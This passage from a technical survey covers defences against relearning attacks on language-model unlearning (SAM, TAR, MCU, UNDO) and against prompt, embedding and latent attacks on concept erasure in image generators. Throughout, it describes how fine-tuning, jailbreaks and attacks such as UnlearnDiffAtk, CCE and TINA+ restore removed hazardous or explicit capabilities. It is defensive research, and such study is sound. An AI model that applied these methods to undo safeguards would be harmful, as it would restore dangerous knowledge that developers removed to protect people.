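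Some of LAT's advantage comes from a lower starting point. Before the attack, RMU scored 28.4% on cybersecurity and RMU with LAT scored 24.4%. The attack then raised both scores by 6.6 points. With gradient ascent, the LAT version gained 28.5 points in biology accuracy and the plain version gained 25.6, but the LAT version started from 26.9%. LAT clearly made the initial unlearning more thorough, but these figures are weaker evidence that it slowed relearning.

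### Moving the attacker to the weights

A relearning attack changes the weights, so a closer simulation would perturb the weights too. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, wrote the problem as

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ; D_f) ] + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. The attacker looks for the nearby weights at which the model has forgotten least. The first term has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help networks generalise to new data.

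Treating the forget loss as linear near θ gives the attacker's best move in one step:

δ* = ρ · ∇ℓ_f(θ) / ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂

This is the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM, applied to weights instead of pixels. Training updates θ using the gradient of the forget loss at θ + δ*. To a first approximation, the method minimises ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂, so it penalises steepness as well as a high loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its forget loss has a sharp valley shaped like 50(w − 1)² and a flat one shaped like 0.1 + 0.5(w − 3)². Ordinary training favors the sharp valley because its minimum loss is 0 rather than 0.1. If a relearning attack then moves the weight by 0.2 from the minimum, the loss rises to 2 in the sharp valley, and the knowledge returns. In the flat valley, the loss rises only to 0.12. The min-max objective with ρ = 0.2 uses these higher losses, so minimizing it favors the flat valley.

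The one-step version also has trouble settling in the sharp valley. At w = 1.2, the attacker moves the weight to 1.4, where the gradient is 40. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update takes w to 0.8, and the next one takes it back to 1.2.

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and unlearned the WMDP biology material in Zephyr-7B. They also tried random changes to the weights, and averaging the weights over the course of training. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, so lower is better:

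| Method | No attack | 20 examples, 1 pass | 40 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random weight changes | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |

SAM helped most when the attacker had only 20 examples and reused them. A single pass over 60 examples still recovered most of the knowledge. Random changes also gave some protection, whereas random noise had done almost nothing for image classifiers attacked with FGSM. Unlike plain NPO, SAM also kept the biology knowledge hidden from an attack based on adversarial prompts.

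The small radius is probably one reason for the limits. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01, because 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. A longer fine-tuning run can move the weights outside this radius, where the objective guarantees nothing. The unlearned models had also lost a good deal of general knowledge. NPO scored 44% on MMLU and NPO with SAM scored 42%, while Sheshadri and colleagues measured 59.9% for the original Zephyr.

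RMU kept much more, at 57%, but resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker resistance to the fact that their version of RMU updates only three layers, while the attacker can fine-tune all of them.

### Simulating whole fine-tuning runs

A single step in weight space is a crude model of an attacker who fine-tunes for hundreds of steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the fine-tuning run itself into the inner loop. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), minimises

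λ_TR · E over attacks A [ L_TR(A(θ); D_f) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_r)

where A(θ) denotes the weights that result when attack A fine-tunes θ. Training works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, which need not be robust.
2. Pick one or more attacks from a collection and run each for 64 fine-tuning steps from the current weights.
3. Measure the tamper-resistance loss L_TR at the attacked weights and compute its gradient there.
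4. Apply that gradient to the weights from before the attack, together with the gradient of a retain loss that preserves ordinary predictions and hidden activations.
5. Discard the attacked weights and repeat, 750 times in the main experiments.

The fourth step treats the attacker's change to the weights as fixed, just as adversarial training on images treats the change to the image as fixed. Danskin's theorem gives less support for doing so here, because it concerns an attacker who has found the maximum of the defender's own loss, while TAR's attacker minimises a different loss and stops after 64 steps. TAR borrows this approximation from meta-learning, which trains models so that later fine-tuning works well, but uses it to try to make fine-tuning work poorly.

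The choice of L_TR was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by making the attacked model's predictions on the forget text as uncertain as possible than by the more obvious method of raising the attacker's cross-entropy. Maximizing uncertainty eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout fine-tuning. With the cross-entropy objective, the loss was enormous for the first few steps and then quickly fell.

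They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks varied the data, the learning rate, the optimiser and the set of weights being trained. The last column is an average over all of them:

| Subject and method | Other knowledge | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
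| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU offered almost no protection, while TAR stayed close to chance on average. It also cost an average of 10.6 points of other knowledge.

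TAR held against most of the 26 attacks, but some failures are not visible in the average. It was less reliable when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights or used some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. These failures are another case of adversarial training's weakness against unseen attacks, here attacks that change the model's weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had added some of the tests after finding attacks that broke earlier versions, and they showed that further training could patch particular weaknesses.

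TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on a TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. Before the attacks, the TAR model's conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1 for the ordinary model.

However, a later paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), tests TAR and SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and reports that simple attacks can defeat such defences.

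### Newer methods under relearning

In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to perturbing hidden activations and tried to make the training more stable. Their method, AGT-AO, begins with ordinary unlearning, then turns on the attacker only when the gradient of the training loss is small, because attacking a model that is changing quickly can ruin it. The method also adds a penalty when the forget and retain gradients point in conflicting directions.

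On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, AGT-AO lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, compared with 28.2% for RMU and 26.4% for LAT. Zephyr's general knowledge score was 58.3%, slightly above the original 58.1%. In a test on fictional authors, Li and colleagues compared the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model that had never seen the authors. Removing the attacker made the result much worse: the logarithm of the p-value, ideally 0, was −9.43 with the attacker and −31.59 without it. Even with the attacker, a statistical test could easily tell the two models apart.

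In the same setting, the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered by more than 60% within 20 relearning steps. AGT-AO's relearning curve was flatter than those of RMU and LAT. Li and colleagues also rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. This alone revived much of the knowledge in models unlearned with the simpler methods, so knowledge can return without any malicious training.

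BLADE, a method from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, uses two nested loops but no attacker. The inner loop takes three steps to repair the retained knowledge, and the outer loop takes one small step to forget. The forget loss for each token is max(0, 0.7 · ln V − H), where V is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the threshold 0.7 · ln V is about 7.3. Once the entropy reaches that threshold, the loss is zero and the token no longer contributes to the forgetting step, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

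BLADE preserved other knowledge well and resisted several kinds of prompt attack, but its performance degraded when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the forget set. They attribute this to training that stops as soon as the tokens count as forgotten, with no safety margin, and suggest adding an adversary in future work. The result is a useful control for the other methods because it shows that a nested loop doesn't protect against relearning unless something in it accounts for the attack.

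BLADE can also forget too much. When it removed the smallest set of fictional authors, the average probability of the correct answers fell to 0.2%. The oracle, a model trained without those authors, gave them 16.6%, partly because some answers are easy to guess. The paper's combined score improves as this probability falls, even when it falls below the oracle's. BLADE confines its changes to a small add-on to the weights, which a developer can switch off to restore the original model. If the developer released the add-on separately, an attacker could switch it off too.

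The 2026 methods that best resist relearning choose more carefully what to change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the directions in which a model's activations vary most across the forget text. Unlearning mainly changed these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

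Their simplified model of training explains why. After T relearning steps, the share of the change that the attack has undone along direction k is about

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If c·σₖ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 30 steps undo 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, they undo 3%.

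Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that training changes the activations mostly along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes part of each layer's output perpendicular to its original value. They also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

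Their relearning test, which Deeb and Roger designed in 2024, guards against simply teaching the model the answers. The attacker trains on 80% of the forgotten facts, and the test covers the other 20%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy means the average probability of the correct option:

| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after relearning | Biology, before | Biology, after relearning |
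|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. MCU did little by itself on these questions, and most of the improvement came from CIR. With both, the model stayed near chance after 100 passes over the attacker's data, and its general knowledge score fell by less than a point. The choice of directions mattered, since cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.6% when Xiao and colleagues removed random directions and 31.6% when they removed the dominant ones.

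Neither technique simulates an attacker during training. Xiao and colleagues also tried SAM, but its benefits were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. TAR has been tested against a wider range of fine-tuning attacks than MCU, so their results don't show which would better resist a determined attacker.

### Starting from fresh weights

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that training a model to behave as if it had forgotten can't be enough. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's on both languages, so that it behaved as if it had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned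 it. The same happened with multiplication and division in a model that was supposed to keep only addition and subtraction.

A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle, relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The two imitators gave nearly identical outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what the old weights still contained.

A simple remedy is therefore to unlearn the material with an ordinary method, then train a fresh model to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. The new model picks up the behaviour but not the suppressed knowledge, which stays in the old weights. In Lee and colleagues' tests, distillation made three unlearning methods, including RMU, much more resistant to relearning, and in some cases nearly as resistant as the oracle. It helped less when the initial unlearning had gone badly, as with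 the arithmetic model, which RMU had left with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, sets

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, and then distils the unlearned model into the damaged copy. A weight of 0.80 with noise of 0.5 becomes 0.35 when α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. Larger values of α erase more of the hidden knowledge and take longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

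In the language and arithmetic tests, UNDO resisted relearning over 500 steps, while SAM deteriorated badly. UNDO's advantage was much smaller on WMDP. It made two unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in a model with 2 billion weights, but general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would add little to the cost by unlearning first.

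Developers can also prepare for removal during the original training. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, masks the gradients from chosen data so that they update only a designated part of the network. The developer can later switch that part off, or delete it before releasing the weights. This avoids searching a finished model for scattered knowledge, but the developer has to decide before training what might need removing, and the method doesn't help with models that are already trained.

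## Erasing concepts from image generators

The developer of an image generator may want to remove nudity, a celebrity's face or an artist's style without training a new model. Concept erasure does this by fine-tuning, as unlearning does for language models, and it has a similar weakness. An attacker can often bring the erased concept back by altering the prompt. Several groups have therefore included such attacks in training. *Receler* (2023), an early example, learns prompts that bring the concept back and trains small added modules to resist them.

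### How a prompt steers the picture

A typical text-to-image diffusion model has three parts (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Acupuncturist*). A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. A denoiser, usually a network design called a U-Net, removes noise from a latent, a compressed version of the image. A decoder then turns the clean latent into the full image.

In training, developers add random noise n to the latent of a captioned picture, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise:

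min over θ of E[ ‖n̂_θ(z, c) − n‖² ]

Here z is the noisy latent, c is the embedding of the caption and n̂_θ is the model's prediction. Generating an image typically takes about 50 denoising steps.

The prompt steers the picture through the difference it makes to these predictions. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

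n̂(z, ∅) + w · [ n̂(z, c) − n̂(z, ∅) ]

Suppose the prediction at one position in the latent is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.3 with "a painting by Van Gogh". With a typical weight of w = 7.5, the model uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

### Turning the prompt against the concept

Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard erasure method, now known as ESD, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. A frozen copy of the original model, n̂₀, supplies the training target:

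min over θ of E[ ‖ n̂_θ(z, c) − ( n̂₀(z, ∅) − η · [ n̂₀(z, c) − n̂₀(z, ∅) ] ) ‖² ]

The minus sign before η reverses the direction in which the prompt originally moved the prediction. In the example, with η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the empty-prompt prediction stays at 0.2, the exaggerated prediction becomes 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.1 = −0.55, so the name "Van Gogh" now steers the image away from his style. The model being edited produces the latents z partway through generating an image of the concept.

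*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two versions of ESD. One erases an artist's style by changing only the cross-attention layers, where the text embedding enters the denoiser. The other changes the remaining layers to erase concepts like nudity, which can appear without the word in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues emphasised that the erasure is in the model's weights, so a user who downloads the model can't simply switch it off as they could an output filter.

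But ESD's loss only covers the model's response to one prompt. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's noise predictions before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions for "naked" also changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" hardly changed. Even without an attack, the erased model still generated nudity for 20% of a set of test prompts.

An attacker can search for a better prompt systematically. One common attack looks for an altered prompt c′ that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original model did for the concept:

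min over c′ of E[ ‖ n̂_θ(z, c′) − n̂₀(z, c) ‖² ]

The most widely used test, UnlearnDiffAtk, optimises a few tokens of the prompt. Another attack, CCE, learns a new token embedding from several pictures of the concept. CCE is less constrained because its embedding need not match any real word, but the attacker must be able to insert that embedding into the model.

### RACE: attacking one step of the denoising

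Searching for prompts across all the denoising steps is too slow to repeat during training, so Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, attack only one step at a time. Their method, RACE, relies on the fact that a diffusion model can act as a classifier. If the model predicts the noise in a noisy picture of a church better with the prompt "church" than with "parachute", "church" is the better label. An embedding that lowers the prediction error on pictures of the erased concept is therefore likely to bring that concept back.

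Each training update has three stages:

1. Run the denoiser to a randomly chosen step.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation δ of the text embedding, at most 0.1 per value, that lowers the noise-prediction error ‖n − n̂_θ(z, c + δ)‖² at that step.
3. Update the denoiser so that c + δ produces ESD's target.

Kim and colleagues first checked that an attack on a single step could make a model edited with ESD generate nudity again. They also found that the perturbation should be applied only to the model being trained, because perturbing the frozen model's input as well made image quality much worse. Training language models on embedding attacks had shown a similar pattern.

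RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 80% to 47%, but image quality suffered, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rising from 18.9 to 25.2. RACE did much better on Van Gogh's style, lowering attack success from 36% to 4% while FID rose only from 19.2 to 20.7. It did little for broader concepts, with attacks still succeeding 68% of the time on violence and 80% on illegal acts.

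The protected region around a concept's embedding can also include nearby concepts. When Kim and colleagues erased parachutes, a classifier recognised 41% of the model's pictures of other objects, compared with 57% after ESD alone. Erasing "nude", "nsfw" and "bare" along with "nudity" lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate only from 47% to 46%, and FID rose to 31.

### AdvUnlearn: a retain set and a new text encoder

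Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, started with much the same combination of ESD and an attacker. Their attacker adds one adjustable token embedding to the front of the prompt and takes 30 gradient steps to match the original model's prediction for the concept. The defender then solves

min over θ of ℓ_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · E[ ‖ n̂_θ(z, c_r) − n̂₀(z, c_r) ‖² ]

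where ℓ_ESD is the ESD loss, c* is the prompt the attacker found and c_r is a harmless prompt. This is a bilevel problem instead of a strict min-max one, because the attacker minimises its own loss instead of maximising the defender's.

The second term keeps ordinary pictures close to those of the original model. Its prompts come from a retain set of 243 phrases such as "a photo of [object]", from which a language model has removed anything related to the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the method on nudity, using Stable Diffusion v1.4:

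| Training | Part updated | UnlearnDiffAtk success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacker | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| ESD with attacker and retain set | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| ESD with attacker and retain set (AdvUnlearn) | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the denoiser, the retain set restored most of the image quality but lost most of the robustness. Moving the training to the text encoder gave a much better compromise. Judging these methods by attack success alone can be misleading. In the fifth row, ESD made the text encoder almost immune to the attack without any adversarial training, but it also ruined ordinary pictures. The table has no version that trains the text encoder with the retain set but without the attacker, so it can't show how much of AdvUnlearn's final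 robustness came from the attacker.

AdvUnlearn lowered the attack success rate from 36% with ESD to 2% for Van Gogh's style, and from 60% to 6% for churches, with better FID than ESD in both cases. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough to erase styles and objects, but erasing nudity required training more layers.

AdvUnlearn's 1,000 updates take about 79 seconds each, or nearly 22 hours in total on one GPU. Training with a one-step attack modelled on FGSM cuts this to about 3.4 hours but raises the attack success rate for nudity to 28.87%. *TEA* (2026) also finds that erasure in the text encoder is more robust, but criticises how much computation AdvUnlearn needs and its effect on image quality.

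A developer can move the trained text encoder into another model without further training. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, which closely resembles v1.4, this lowered the success rate of attacks that elicit nudity from 96% to 16%. In DreamShaper, which is less similar, the rate fell only from 90% to 61%. An attacker who has the weights can also undo the defense by putting the original text encoder back, because the denoiser is unchanged.

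AdvUnlearn also does worse against CCE, the attack that learns a new embedding. CCE succeeded 39% of the time on nudity, 28% on Van Gogh and 36% on churches. *SuMa* (2025) reports that CCE defeats both AdvUnlearn and RACE.

### STEREO and AEGIS

STEREO (Srivatsan et al., 2025) searches for many ways to revive the concept before the final erasure. Its first stage alternates between searching for an embedding that brings the concept back and erasing the concept again, so each search has to find a different embedding. Its second stage erases the concept against the collected embeddings, using an anchor concept to help preserve other content.

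STEREO resists CCE much better, but *SuMa* reports that its image quality is lower. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also finds that STEREO is among the most robust methods but is significantly worse at preserving related concepts.

AEGIS, by Li and colleagues, changes the erasure target as well as the attack. They argue that ESD is weak because a single word such as "nudity" may lie far from the centre of the concept. They therefore search for an embedding c′ for which the original model's prediction is close to both its own and the edited model's predictions for the concept's name. ESD's target then pushes away from c′ instead of from the name. Adding this target to ESD, without attacking the prompt during training, lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 76% to 26%.

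AEGIS does not use a retain set. It penalises the distance between the new and original weights, but only when the penalty's gradient conflicts with that of the erasure loss. Li and colleagues argue that a few hundred prompts cannot represent everything the model should keep, and that a retain set may reteach the erased concept.

The next table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on three concepts. The RACE and AdvUnlearn figures come from those methods' own papers, and the others from Li and colleagues.

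| Method | Nudity | FID after erasing nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73% | 18.2 | 36% | 60% |
| RACE | 47% | 25.2 | 4% | 38% |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 21% | 19.3 | 2% | 6% |
| STEREO | 14% | 18.3 | 30% | 28% |
| AEGIS | 8% | 17.4 | 12% | 6% |

AEGIS does best on nudity, but AdvUnlearn matches it on churches and beats it on Van Gogh. Li and colleagues report a much larger lead over AdvUnlearn because they applied both methods to the denoiser, where AdvUnlearn is weakest. AEGIS was less robust to a second attack, P4D, which succeeded 36% of the time on Van Gogh and 28% on churches. On the newer Stable Diffusion v2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 27% of the time on nudity.

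### The weakness of the simulated attacker

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, traced part of the problem to the inner attack. The attacker's loss is an average over all denoising steps and all possible noise, which would take far too much computation to calculate exactly. AdvUnlearn estimates it from one new random sample at each attack step, while RACE uses a single sample for the whole attack.

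Yin and colleagues ran ten attack steps against partly erased models and compared three sampling methods. They scored the resulting pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description:

| Samples used in the attack | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 |
| 10, as in AdvUnlearn | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 |
| 1, as in RACE | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 |

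With few samples, the attacker found embeddings that depicted the concept less well, so training had less to correct. Ten samples were enough for Van Gogh but not for nudity, which fits AdvUnlearn's much better results on Van Gogh. As with one-step attacks on image classifiers, an inner maximisation that uses less compute can leave failures that a stronger attack finds later.

S-GRACE keeps the single sample but adds a term that rewards embeddings whose meaning is close to the concept, as measured by the original text encoder. This raised the average score from 23.79 to 24.73, still below the 100-sample attack's 26.22. The comparison may overstate the added term's benefit, because the text encoder is itself part of a CLIP model. Erasing a concept with S-GRACE takes about four minutes.

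### Starting from a half-finished picture

A stronger search over prompts still tests only one of the denoiser's two inputs. The other is the noisy latent, and an attacker who controls it can leave out the text altogether. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues proposed a test that does this:

1. The original model draws a picture of the concept.
2. The tester adds noise to the picture, up to an intermediate denoising step.
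3. The erased model finishes the picture with an empty prompt.
4. A classifier estimates how confidently the result shows the concept.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, applied this test, starting 60% of the way back to pure noise, to robust erasure methods. They erased ten kinds of object at once from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.85 for ESD, 0.69 for AdvUnlearn and 0.62 for STEREO. The figures for nudity were 0.87, 0.72 and 0.65.

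These SDXL results are weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the methods had not erased the objects well. With ordinary prompts, the classifier still found the erased objects in about 70% of the pictures from AdvUnlearn and STEREO, compared with 87% for the original model. Deng and colleagues also report a second score, but they contradict themselves by defining it as similarity to the original picture and then treating higher values as better erasure.

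Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, provide a clearer comparison. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tried seven attacks. One of them, TINA+, uses no text. It works back from a picture to a noisy latent from which the erased model may redraw it. The percentages show how often a classifier recognised the style:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | TINA+ | FID |
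|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO blocked nearly every attempt to find a prompt, but TINA+ still recovered the style about half the time or more. AdvUnlearn did worse than plain ESD against both CCE and TINA+. This is less surprising given that its standard version changes only the text encoder, so a test that bypasses the text is almost a test of the original denoiser. STEREO's result differs sharply from that of Li and colleagues, who found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 30% of the time on the same style. Comparisons between papers are therefore as unreliable here as for language models.

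In the min-max objective, the perturbation set contains the prompts and embeddings but not the noisy latents. A model can therefore resist every prompt and still fail when an attacker changes the latent, just as a classifier trained under an ℓ∞ limit can fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Xiahou and colleagues distinguish an online service, where attackers can only send prompts and see the pictures, from a published model, where they control the whole process. Only attackers with the published model can choose the latent freely, although an online service that edits users' pictures may give attackers some of the same control.

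Testers also cannot easily tell how much of a recovered picture comes from what the model retains of the concept, because they begin with an image of the concept and the noisy latent still carries traces of its layout and colours. A model that had never seen the concept, like the oracle in research on language-model unlearning, would be a useful control, but Deng and colleagues' comparison does not include one.

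### Erasing the picture as well as the prompt

Xiang and colleagues' own method, VisualErase, trains the denoiser directly on noisy pictures of the concept. They pair each source picture with an edited copy that lacks the concept but keeps the rest of the scene, for example by adding clothes or turning a Van Gogh painting into a realistic image. If z_src and z_ref are the latents of the source and the copy, the noisy source at a given step is z = α·z_src + σ·n, where α and σ set the amounts of picture and noise. The denoiser learns to predict

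( z − α · z_ref ) / σ

This is the noise prediction that would turn the noisy source into the edited copy. For example, suppose a value is 1.0 in the source and 0.2 in the copy, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and n = 0.5. The noisy value is then 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.16)/0.6, or about 1.57. Removing that much noise gives (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.57)/0.8 ≈ 0.2, the value in the copy.

Training applies this target both with the source picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. A separate loss term keeps the model's predictions on the edited copies close to the original model's. The style experiment used 1,000 pairs made from 100 source pictures. The most successful of the seven attacks recovered Van Gogh's style 0% of the time, Taylor Swift's face 8% and nudity 0.1%.

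VisualErase simulates no attacker, so adversarial training isn't necessary to resist these attacks. But TINA+ is not an entirely unseen attack, because VisualErase's training includes noisy pictures of the concept with no prompt. An attack that starts from a different kind of latent might work better.

Deng and colleagues keep the adversarial search but use it to edit more of the model. Their method, AVCE, runs ten searches around the concept's embedding for directions that revive the concept, and combines these directions into one especially vulnerable point. It uses that point to edit the cross-attention layers, and also edits the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other and receive no text. Fine-tuning then removes what these edits miss.

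In the test that starts from half-finished pictures, AVCE lowered the classifier's confidence to 0.18 on the ten objects in SDXL. Three prompt attacks succeeded 15–17% of the time against AVCE and 68–80% against STEREO, and the two methods had almost the same FID. The confidence score is low partly because Deng and colleagues designed AVCE around this kind of test. They did not try attacks tailored to AVCE or check whether fine-tuning the edited model brings the concepts back. Relearning attacks have often restored knowledge that language models seemed to have lost, so the missing fine-tuning test matters especially for image generators with published weights.
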